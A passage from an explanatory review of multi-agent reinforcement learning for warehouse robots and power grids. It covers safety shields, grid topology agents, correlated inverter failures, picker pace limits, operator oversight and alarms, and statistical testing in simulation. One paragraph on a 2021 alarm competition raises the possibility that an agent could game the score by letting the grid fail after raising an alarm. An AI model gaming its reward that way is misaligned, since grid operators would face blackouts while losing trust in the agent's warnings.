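*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) addresses robots that see only their immediate surroundings and cannot communicate. An engineer describes safe behaviour for the whole group, and software turns the description into one shield per robot. Like Carr and colleagues' shield, each one uses past observations to track which situations are still possible. In one example, two robots that can't see each other reach their targets by following the same agreed sequence.

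In the tests, robots moved at random on tiny grids. The first three rows are for two robots and the last three are for three, all on a 4-by-4 grid with nine cells blocked. "Sight" is the number of cells a robot can see in each direction.

| Shield | Sight | Runs with a collision | Runs where a shield found no safe action | Runs where all robots arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
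| Cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| None | Not applicable | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield prevented collisions mostly by keeping robots still. The permissive shield prevented them while letting nearly every pair of robots reach their destinations, but with three robots that could see only a short distance, it often had no action it could guarantee was safe. Even staying put could not be approved, because another robot might move into the same cell, so stopping is not an obvious fallback. Better sight reduced these failures from 41.4% to 2.2%, which is a strong argument for spending money on sensors before more elaborate shields.

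In this study, a collision means two robots ending a move in the same cell. The definition leaves out two robots swapping cells, which would be a head-on crash on a real floor. An engineer would have to add that case before using such a shield.

### Dividing up a power grid

On a grid, each substation, region or line can have its own agent. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the Dutch grid company TenneT, uses an agent for each region to propose a topology action and a coordinator to choose one. The coordinator can compare the proposals, whereas in earlier designs it had to pick a substation before that substation's agent had proposed an action.

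Of several combinations tested on the 14-substation grid, the best paired a learned coordinator with regional agents that did not learn. These agents simulated their options and proposed the one with the lowest peak line loading. This combination essentially solved the task when no lines failed. Learned regional agents under a coordinator with fixed rules did worse than a single agent running the whole grid.

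Training both levels at once was also harder. A regional agent may propose a good action that the coordinator ignores, and then neither learns that the action was good. Training one level at a time avoids this and makes it easier to tell which level caused a mistake.

Random line failures made the task much harder. A controller that simulated every action one step ahead survived 96% of the time without failures but only 7.7% with them. The best combination did far better in some training runs but got stuck at a lower level in others. The simulations took so long that only two of its ten runs finished, so its reliability is still uncertain.

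De Mol and colleagues also restricted the agents to arrangements in which every busbar in use has at least two lines. This reduces the number of available actions from 178 to 73 and ensures that losing one line does not disconnect a generator or a group of consumers. They call this "structural N-1 security", but it is weaker than the N-1 rule because the remaining lines may still overload.

In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues went further and gave each of the grid's 20 lines its own agent, with a learned manager that selects which one acts. Each agent receives data on its own line and a summary of neighbouring ones. Without the summary, the agents survived an average of 785 of 8,064 steps in testing, little better than the 647 steps for doing nothing. Data on a single line is evidently not enough to predict where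 redirected power will go.

In both studies, only one substation could switch at each step. Fabrizio and colleagues explain that simultaneous switching may have unpredictable effects. The newer benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used allows different regions to act at the same time, so two actions that are safe separately can again be unsafe together. Suppose a line between two regions carries 160 megawatts and has a limit of 200. One region's action would add 25 megawatts and the other's 30. Each action passes its own check, at 185 and 190 megawatts, but together they bring the line to 215, or ρ = 1.08. A check has to simulate the combined action, so regional control centres with separate agents would need to exchange their plans before switching.

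Voltage control is better suited to many agents, because thousands of inverters already adjust themselves locally. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common benchmark with 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters, each with an agent that sees only its own zone. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) applied the Lagrangian method to agents that control electric-car charging. Compared with other learning methods, it reduced voltage violations by about 45% and unmet charging demand by up to 35%. This is useful progress, but more than half of the violations remain. Feng and colleagues' monotone controllers are a better starting point where their model applies, because the proof covers all the inverters acting together.

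### When identical controllers fail together

Controllers that neither communicate nor learn can still endanger a grid if they all follow the same rule. Germany discovered this with its solar panels. Döring, a consultant at the energy firm Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements from 2005 and 2006 that made generators on low-voltage networks switch off immediately if the grid frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2. The rule made sense for any single installation, because disconnecting a generator helps bring down a frequency that is too high, and at the time there was too little solar power for the combined effect to matter.

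By 2011, about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could switch off at once, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. The reserves of the whole European grid could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts. Suppose a surplus of 2 gigawatts on a sunny day pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz, the threshold at which the solar inverters shut off. Because frequency is almost the same across the grid, all the inverters reach the threshold together and disconnect their panels. The surplus becomes a shortage of 7 gigawatts, and the frequency plunges.

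Grid companies and the solar industry worked out a remedy in FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011). About 315,000 installations needed new settings, at a cost of 65 to 175 million euros, and most required a technician's visit. Some inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The study proposed giving about two-thirds of the installations different shut-off frequencies, depending on inverter type, so they would not all disconnect at once.

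The government made the changes compulsory in July 2012 and allowed three years. About 200,000 installations had new settings by August 2014, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports delays because so many owners, installers, manufacturers and network companies had to take part. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* says that all the affected systems above 10 kilowatts now have the new settings. Germany found a similar problem at low frequencies. Wind, biomass and other plants totalling 27 gigawatts would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid would need them most, so about 21,000 more installations had to change.

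A company could create the same danger by copying one learned policy to thousands of devices, and it would be harder to spot because nobody wrote the threshold down. Suppose each of 1,000 inverters has a 1% chance of wrongly disconnecting during a disturbance. If their errors are independent, about ten disconnect each time, and more than 30 almost never do. If all 1,000 run the same policy and receive the same reading, usually none disconnects, but in one disturbance out of 100 they all do. The average is ten in both cases, so the two fleets can't be distinguished by testing single inverters.

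Separately trained policies may not solve this, because they can learn the same threshold from the same data. Designers can instead require a gradual response and vary the settings between devices, as Germany did. Warehouse robots need some variation too. If four identical robots meet at a crossing and each gives way to the one on its right, none moves. Giving every robot a different priority number breaks the tie.

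## Working with warehouse staff and control-room operators

A company can't program its staff the way it programs robots to give way to one another. In a warehouse, an agent may tell people where to go next while its robots move among them, so workers need protection from unreasonable demands. In a control room, people supervise the agent and have to take over when it fails, so they need enough time and information to correct a mistake.

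### Directing pickers as if they were robots

Krnjaic and colleagues, from the warehouse automation company Dematic and the University of Edinburgh, trained agents to run simulated warehouses in which human pickers and vehicles work together. A vehicle carries the order, and a picker meets it at the shelf and loads the item. The system makes each decision in three steps:

1. A manager agent receives all the orders and every worker's position and destination. It assigns each free picker and vehicle to a zone, such as an aisle.
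2. The worker's own policy chooses a shelf location within that zone.
3. An ordinary shortest-path program works out the route.

The zones make learning easier. In the Large warehouse, each policy chooses among about 58 locations instead of 1,276.

The researchers compared this system with two rules Dematic uses. Under *Follow Me*, several vehicles follow one picker. Under *Pick, Don't Move*, each picker stays in one zone and the vehicles come to them. The table gives order-lines per hour, averaged over the last 50 of 10,000 training episodes. The last column gives the best result with a manager, divided by the number of pickers.

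| Warehouse | Pickers and vehicles | Follow Me | Pick, Don't Move | Best learned, no manager | Best learned, with manager | Per picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 and 8 | 901.3 | 783.6 | 1,053.0 | 1,030.8 | 258 |
| Medium | 6 and 12 | 1,098.1 | 982.2 | 1,206.4 | 1,242.1 | 207 |
| Large | 8 and 16 | 1,230.2 | 1,123.9 | 1,263.9 | 1,370.9 | 171 |
| Disjoint (two halves joined by a passage) | 4 and 16 | 568.4 | 677.4 | 739.8 | 803.5 | 201 |

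In the Large warehouse, the best method picked 11.4% more than Follow Me and 22.0% more than Pick, Don't Move. Most of the gain over Follow Me came from the manager, since learning without one beat Follow Me by less than 3%. Neither of Dematic's rules was better in every warehouse, so a system that adapts to the building is appealing.

The simulated pickers always go where the learned policy sends them. Each picker earns a reward of 0.1 per item loaded, vehicles earn 0.1 for each item received and each order delivered, and every worker loses 0.01 per time step. The reward does not depend on fatigue. If a picker rests for ten steps and delays the last order by ten steps, every worker loses 0.1, as much as a picker earns for one item. The two halves of the Disjoint warehouse might hold regular and frozen goods, but the reward would be the same if one picker spent the whole shift in the frozen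 half. Krnjaic and colleagues leave employee welfare to future work.

Real pickers also take breaks, help colleagues and refuse instructions. If each of eight pickers independently departs from one instruction in ten, at least one departs from the plan in 57% of rounds. Some departures would improve the plan. An experienced worker might walk ahead and wait where the next vehicle is likely to be needed, but a simulated picker can't, because the software lets pickers choose only locations that a vehicle is already heading for. Before using such a system, a company should at least test it with simulated pickers who tire, pause and refuse instructions.

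### Robots, pace and injuries

Krnjaic and colleagues also simulated goods-to-person picking. Their best method beat an industry rule by 27% on one layout and 28% on another, but they did not model the worker at the station. Much of the evidence on injuries in robotic warehouses is about these workers, who may have to work faster when the goods arrive faster.

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They associate robots with 40% fewer severe injuries, which cause people to miss work, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. Total injuries therefore rise wherever non-severe injuries were originally more than about half as common as severe ones. Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, but the remaining work is more repetitive, and the researchers attribute at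 least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to its faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) adds that non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two to three times those at traditional sites.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on severe injuries. According to Engadget, the investigative outlet Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor cites a similar figure of 54% for 2019 from the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition. But Amazon's own figures for 2022, reported in Retail Brew (2023), show that injuries that caused missed work were 18% less common at robotic sites, and all recordable injuries were 15% less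 common.

Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the difference. The study by Ravindran and colleagues counts a strain that puts someone on light duty as non-severe, but other counts may class it as serious. Simple comparisons also mix the effect of robots with other differences between buildings. Ravindran and colleagues tried to separate these by comparing changes over time, so their result deserves more weight. However, their data cover only one company and end in 2020.

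The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand. The project team studied pickers in robotic warehouses, who averaged 2,398 picks per ten-hour shift, and proposed a limit of 1,940, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks, to protect their backs. Software would have enforced the limit by pausing a worker's screen, but Amazon did not adopt the proposal. An earlier project, Soteria, had linked fewer injuries to two temporary pandemic policies, which suspended discipline for slow work and allowed more time off. Amazon's leaders declined to make these policies permanent, citing productivity and on-time delivery.

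Elderwand's figures leave it unclear how much a limit would help. The project team estimated a 19.1% reduction in the risk of muscle and joint injuries. The limit would cut the average number of picks by the same 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But the team also found that each additional 100 picks per shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would imply a reduction of only 3% to 4%.

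Amazon replied that a pilot showed the Elderwand intervention was ineffective. According to the Senate report, however, the project team had described the pilot as too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the limit's effect. Amazon also calls Soteria's analysis flawed and notes that a judge in Washington state ruled that regulators had not shown that its pace of work was hazardous.

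Amazon's strongest evidence is that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. The company attributes the speed to storing products closer to customers. This is good evidence that fast delivery does not require more injuries overall, but faster picking could still raise the risk for a given worker if other improvements outweigh that effect. Injury records may also miss some of the harm. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of the company's US warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

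### Making pace a constraint

An agent that maximises the pick rate will push people to work as fast as the model allows, so the designer should set a separate limit on each person's pace. This limit should apply per hour as well as per shift, because at the average rate in the Elderwand study, a picker would work too fast for about 7.3 hours before reaching 1,940 picks. When a picker approaches either limit, the agent can slow the flow of goods, send work to someone else or offer a different task.

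In Krnjaic and colleagues' simulation of the Small warehouse, each picker completes 225 order-lines an hour under Follow Me and 258 under the manager, so both rates would exceed 216 an hour. The comparison is rough because these pickers walk between shelves and an order-line can include several items. Each company would need to set its own limits for each job, with advice from specialists in physical strain.

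The limit also has to stay fixed when output rises. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what staff at a site achieve in a given week. If an agent speeds up the work under such a policy, the faster pace can become next week's expectation, and improving the agent further can raise it again.

Workers should be able to refuse an instruction without lowering their measured rate. The Senate report describes automated systems that start disciplinary procedures when people can't keep up. Under such a system, few workers would dare to press a "decline" button.

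### Supervising an agent that is usually right

Human supervision is a weak safeguard against an agent's bad decisions if the agent rarely makes mistakes, because people are poor at watching for rare events. Grid companies nevertheless often present it as the safeguard.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, or to assume that all is well because the computer has raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. Suppose an agent makes ten suggestions a day, one in 200 is wrong, and each operator is on duty for a quarter of them. Each operator would receive a wrong suggestion about once every 80 days. After weeks of correct suggestions, careful checking is likely to seem a waste of time.

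Operators also lose skills they don't practise. If an agent needs help once a month and 30 operators take turns on duty, each of them takes over about once every two and a half years. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the hardest cases. Regular simulator sessions would help, as would periods in which operators run the grid without the agent.

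Operators also need time to take over. An operator who has not been following events must first find out what is wrong and what the agent has already done. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, call this the "out-of-the-loop" effect. They consider 35 minutes' warning ideal and 10 minutes too short to study the problem properly. The last stage of the Iberian blackout took 27 seconds, so relying on an operator to step in is not a usable fallback for events of that kind.

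Some control-room software already acts without an operator's prior approval. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid company, describes an AI tool that chooses and activates control energy, the reserve power that balances the grid, while operators regularly check the results. Checking afterwards can reveal a pattern of poor choices but cannot prevent the first one, so the limits on such a tool have to take effect without operator intervention.

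### Scoring agents on their warnings

Marot and colleagues, from RTE and several research institutes, ran a competition in 2021 in which agents had to operate a grid and warn a human when they were likely to fail. About 100 participants entered. The organisers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks of operating a third of a 118-substation grid, with a simulated opponent disconnecting a line about once a day. Grid operating cost made up 70% of the score and alarm quality 30%.

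For each simulated week, the alarm score was:

- 100 if there was no blackout;
- 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F if there was a blackout and the agent had raised an alarm m minutes earlier, with m between 10 and 60;
- −200 if there was a blackout without such an alarm.

The factor F was 1 if the alarm named the correct area out of three and 0.67 if it named the wrong one. The scores published for the two best agents fit a more lenient formula than the printed one, with the fraction |35 − m| / 25 squared. An alarm that named the wrong area 20 minutes before a blackout earned 42.7 points, but would earn about 27 under the printed formula.

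To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget grew by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a useful alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the published scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area. Of the seven blackouts without a useful alarm, six had a warning only ten minutes ahead and one had a warning 75 minutes ahead. The late alarms often came just after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

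The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 days it kept the grid running, so most were not followed by a blackout within the hour. Some may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator would have had to investigate them all.

The winner searched through sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if it found none that would relieve an existing overload. The runner-up relied more on simple rules and used up its budget faster. It had less than one unit left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

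Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other controllers, one that did nothing and one that simulated its options. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a useful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the controller that did nothing, but in only 10 for the more capable one. Adding a simulation of the loss of each line that the opponent could attack raised these figures to 21 and 13. A better controller's failures are harder to warn about because it solves the simple problems and fails for more complicated reasons. The rules also raised unnecessary alarms about overloads that the more capable controller could handle.

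Under this scoring, an agent that had raised an alarm could also, in principle, earn points by letting the grid fail 35 minutes later. Marot and colleagues found no sign of this in the blackouts they examined, but anyone who trains an agent directly on such a score should check for it again.

No operators took part in the competition. The alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, and the operator's attention was a number that fell by one with each alarm. The results show how well agents can predict their own failures, and the winner's five out of eight is too low for an operator to stop watching. Finding out whether a person could have prevented the blackouts after a timely warning would require experiments with people.

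### From simulated operators to real ones

AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, rail and air traffic control, is preparing such experiments. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP, and its partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT. The project covers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. It has extended Grid2Op and built an interface that displays an agent's recommendations. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) also list an alarm function and several kinds of reinforcement learning agent.

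CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official account of the project's work up to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. It gives no results from operators. The most useful measure would be how often operators accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

TenneT's control room already has an AI tool, GridOptions, which recommends topology actions to relieve congestion later the same day or the next day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). It uses optimisation to search for a varied set of good plans. Although it is not a reinforcement learning agent, operators also have to decide whether to trust its advice. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the tool presents evidence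 for and against several options so that operators compare them instead of simply accepting or rejecting one. This is meant to prevent both blind acceptance and blanket rejection, which is a sensible reason for the design but doesn't show that it works.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observing TenneT's operators, describes a control room with too much information spread over too many systems. Operators receive advice from the tool but can't reply to it. For example, an operator who knows that a maintenance crew needs a certain line out of service can reject a plan that uses the line, but it would be more useful to tell the tool about the outage and ask for another plan. A new agent with its own screen could easily make the information overload worse.

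*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room experiment in which a reinforcement learning system supported participants' decisions. Participants who trusted the system more reacted faster. Those who considered it more important trusted it more, but felt that it added to their workload. These are correlations, so they don't show that trust made anyone faster. A fast reaction is useful only if the advice is right, and high trust would make wrong advice more dangerous.

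### Do explanations improve decisions?

Operators can't see from a neural network's output why it recommends an action. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, call this an open challenge and plan to develop *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. Suppose an agent recommends splitting a substension when a line is at ρ = 0.97, and the explanation is that it would have done nothing if ρ were below 0.95. An operator who knows the meter can be wrong by 3% then has a good reason to check the reading before switching.

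An explanation can also be a simpler model of the agent, such as the decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds extracted from their neural network. The tree's rules are the actual reasons for a decision if the tree makes it, but if the tree only describes the network, its rules may give a simple reason that differs from how the network reached the decision.

Grid researchers have not yet shown that explanations improve operators' decisions rather than just making them more confident. Marzari and colleagues present a plan, and the AI4REALNET report lists tools and test procedures. A proper test would mix good and bad recommendations, show explanations to only some operators, and record which recommendations each group accepts.

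Suppose explanations raise the acceptance of good recommendations from 80% to 90%, and of bad ones from 30% to 50%. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, operators would carry out 25 bad actions instead of 15, though they would probably call the explanations helpful. A useful explanation has to make bad recommendations easier to reject. Until someone tests whether explanations do this for grid operators, a grid company should use them to help investigate decisions and should not loosen any limit because of them.

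### Options, alarms and overrides

Grid agents would mostly begin as advisers, so the first design question is how many options to show. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that produces a set of topology actions in under a second, checks them against the N-1 rule and leaves the choice to the operator. The operator is much slower, and if studying one option takes five minutes, five options use 25 of the 35 minutes available.

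Two or three options seem reasonable, provided they differ in kind. One might use only switching and another mostly redispatch, shown beside a forecast of what would happen if operators did nothing. The system in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) has a single setting for the balance between switching and redispatch, which would make it easy to generate such a set. When operators have only a few minutes to act, the screen should show one plan that they have approved in advance.

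The threshold for an alarm depends on how harmful a missed blackout is compared with a needless alarm. If an unannounced blackout is 50 times as harmful, raising an alarm is worthwhile at a blackout probability of only 2%. But 49 out of 50 alarms at that probability would be needless, and operators would soon stop taking them seriously. A quiet on-screen indicator can show moderate risk, so that the audible alarm is kept for cases where the agent finds no plan that would still work after the loss of another component. The alarm should name the area and line concerned, since the competition agents were weakest at this. An attention budget is useful in training, but in a real control room it must never block an urgent alarm.

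The rules for overriding the agent should be settled before anyone needs them, whatever the law requires of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends describing each supervisor's competence, authority and responsibilities. Its example is air traffic controllers, who are trained in the system's known limitations and have the authority to change flight paths. A grid operator on duty should likewise be able to reject any recommendation without a manager's permission, because waiting for permission uses up the time to act. Loosening a limit should require a second qualified person, because a mistake there affects every later decision. In a warehouse, anyone should be able to stop a robot, but only trained staff should restart it.

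The system also needs a plan for alarms that nobody answers. On a grid, the software could call a second operator after five minutes. If nobody has answered by 20 minutes before the expected failure, a conventional controller could start a redispatch plan that operators have approved in advance, while the generators still have time to respond. The agent should not carry out its own preferred action, because it raised the alarm when it had no good plan. Pressing "acknowledge" should not cancel the countdown, since it shows only that someone heard the alarm.

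A picker who doesn't respond may be on a break, have a flat handset battery or be lying injured in an aisle. The agent can give the order to someone else at once, but it should keep robots out of that aisle until a person has confirmed where the picker is.

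## Testing in simulation and how much evidence is enough

Shields, certificates and human supervisors can make a harmful failure less likely, but a company still needs to know how likely one is. To estimate this, engineers stop training the agent, run it through many simulated episodes and count the failures. Even if they count none, the agent may still have some chance of failing.

### What a clean record proves

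Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would turn out this well.

An agent that keeps a simulated grid running for 100 separate months may still fail in 3% of months. At that rate, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is 31%. To show that the agent fails less than once in 100 years, engineers would need 300 simulated years (3,600 months) without a failure.

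Real robots collect evidence more slowly. Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million failure-free hours, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days. At a rate of one failure per million hours, the fleet would still have a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

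### When the trials are not independent

Robots in one building share its floor, network and software, so a fault that appears only on damp days may affect all of them at once. For such a fault, 125 days of testing count as 125 trials, not three million. The bound is then 3/125, or 2.4% of days, almost nine days a year. A test that runs from May to September also misses the winter peak. Simulated months have the same weakness if they all come from the same few years of weather.

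The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero. With monthly updates, 1,000 robots collect only 720,000 hours per version, which is too few to rule out a rate of four failures per million hours. Engineers may be able to carry over some evidence when an update changes task assignment but not the braking software, but they have to justify doing so explicitly.

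### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator and then correcting for it. Each simulated run i gets a weight w_i, the probability of its conditions in reality divided by their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ w_i f_i,

where N is the number of runs and f_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

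Suppose one aisle crossing in 1,000 has a wet patch, and a robot slides into a rack on 2% of wet crossings. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000 crossings. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 crossings would probably contain no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.03%, which is 15 times the true rate.

Now suppose the engineer puts a wet patch in half of the 10,000 crossings. About 5,000 are wet, and about 100 of those end in a collision. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

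100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002,

which is the true rate. Chance would typically shift this estimate by about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need five million crossings to be as precise.

The gain applies only to the hazard the engineer chose. If the 5,000 dry crossings contain no failures, the failure rate on dry floors could be as high as 0.06%, or 30 times the estimate. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often floors are wet. If one crossing in 100 is actually wet, the risk is ten times the calculated figure.

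Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, describe a method that learns which disturbances to make more frequent in each state. They tested it on four simulated systems, including a car approaching a pedestrian, with failure rates of about 2 to 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the estimates from ordinary simulation were off by 28% to 81% on average, and those from the new method by 6% to 18%.

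The same experiments show how a search can miss a type of failure. In a test on a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right, an older form of importance sampling learned to push it in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by about half. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that these methods also need many examples of failure before they can learn where failures occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of samples, which should make such results easier to rely on.

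### Other ways to need fewer trials

In an *adversarial search*, a program looks for failures by varying the disturbances, such as when a person steps out or which power line fails, and keeping the changes that bring the agent closer to an accident. *Adaptive stress testing* is a version that looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. These searches are good for finding faults to repair, but as Delecki and colleagues point out, they tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored. They also don't produce a failure rate, and a search may find nothing only because it was poorly done.

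Some lists of hazards are short enough to test completely. A common test grid with 118 substations has 186 lines and 62 generators, so it can lose any one of 248 components. A week has 2,016 five-minute steps. Testing every single loss at every step takes about 500,000 simulations, or 83 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Following the agent's response for another half-hour after each loss would add about eight hours. Testing every pair of losses would take a week of computing, even without the agent's response. Complete testing of single losses is practical and should be routine, although it covers only the weeks that engineers simulate.

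Engineers can also replay recorded operations, which include real demand, faults and mistakes. Replay works better for a grid than for a warehouse. Consumers use about the same amount of power however the lines are connected, so a simulator can combine recorded demand with the agent's switching. In a warehouse, sending a robot down a different aisle changes how nearby people and robots move, and the recording doesn't show those changes.

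Engineers comparing two versions of a controller should run both on the same scenarios. Krame Kadurha and colleagues did this with 764 simulated weeks. Their full controller completed 706, and a version without one of its optimisers completed 682. In 62 weeks only one version succeeded, the full controller in 43 and the reduced one in 19. If the optimiser made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would raise that probability to about one in 30, making the evidence weaker.

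### What the grid competitions tested

The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions show what testing in simulation has found so far. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues describes how most editions made the task harder.

| Edition | Grid and main difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, switching only | Two winners, both using deep reinforcement learning |
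| 2020, first contest | 36 substations, planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a graph neural network |
| 2020, robustness track | 36 substations, an opponent that disconnects lines | Neural network trained by an evolutionary method |
| 2020, adaptability track | 118 substations, varying shares of renewable power | The same team and approach |
| 2021 | 36 substations, alarms for operators | Search through action sequences, with rules and a learned model |
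| 2022 | 118 substations, 40% renewable power, batteries | Tree search modelled on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go |
| 2023 | The 2022 task again | PPO for switching and an optimiser for generators |

The organisers of the first power network challenge ranked the finalists on only ten secret scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that one of the winning teams first trained its agent to imitate good actions.

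*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the second contest of 2020, the best documented one, which had more than 300 participants and a final test of 24 simulated weeks per track. An immediate blackout scored −100, lasting as long as an agent that does nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. A further 20 points were available for cutting operating costs, but no team earned any of these points.

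A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. It trained its neural network by making random changes and keeping those that improved the score, which added about ten points in the final days. The team that came second in the adaptability track, with 49.32 points, used no learning. Its program simulated up to 200 switching actions and chose among them. Every team in the top ten also simulated the actions its agent proposed before taking them, so none relied on a learned policy alone.

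There were nine robustness weeks, out of 24, that no agent completed, and most of them were in winter, when demand is high. The seven adaptability weeks that no agent completed all had large shares of renewable power, some of them 32%, slightly above the 10% to 30% in the training data. An average score doesn't show these clusters of failures, which a grid company would need to know about before winter.

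The organisers kept the final test separate from the development test, and one team lost ten points when it moved to the new scenarios. Luck can produce such a drop even without tuning. Suppose 100 equally good agents each have a 60% chance of completing any given week. On 24 weeks, the luckiest will probably complete at least 20, or 83%, even though its chance of completing a new week is still 60%. The risk of mistaking luck for skill grows with the number of attempts, and teams made more than 2,700 submissions during development that year. TU Delft counted 410 submissions from only 12 teams in its 2023 edition.

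Later results improved slowly. Marot and colleagues note that both leading agents in the 2021 alarm competition reused actions that Baidu's agent had learned. In 2022, the teams in second and third place used no learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* found in 2023 that the best agents still failed in more than 30% of test scenarios. A test of 24 weeks is also too short to measure progress precisely, because an agent that completes 16 of the weeks could have a true completion rate from about 47% to 82%.

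The latest successor is the power grid contest, one of three planned for 2026 in AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*, alongside rail and air traffic. Krame Kadurha and colleagues finished among the top five during development, and their controller then completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test. This is a clear advance, and the larger test narrows the likely range for the completion rate to between 86% and 94%. Keeping lines disconnected to prevent attacks explains little of the advance. In local tests without this tactic, the controller faced 38 times as many attacks but still completed 679 of 764 weeks, compared with 706 when it used the tactic.

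Failing in 19 of 208 weeks would mean a blackout about every 11 weeks. The test grid is under unusual strain (doing nothing fails in 80% of local test weeks), so this rate is not a forecast for a real grid. But even a perfect result on 208 weeks would not rule out a failure rate of 1.4% a week, which amounts to a 53% chance of at least one blackout in a year.

### Where simulators differ from reality

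All these results depend on how closely the simulator matches the equipment. On power grids, one difference is that Grid2Op uses synthetic demand and generation data, produced under what Marchesini and colleagues call "ideal conditions". They consider more realistic simulators necessary before deployment. Synthetic demand data may leave out unusual combinations, such as a heatwave during a public holiday.

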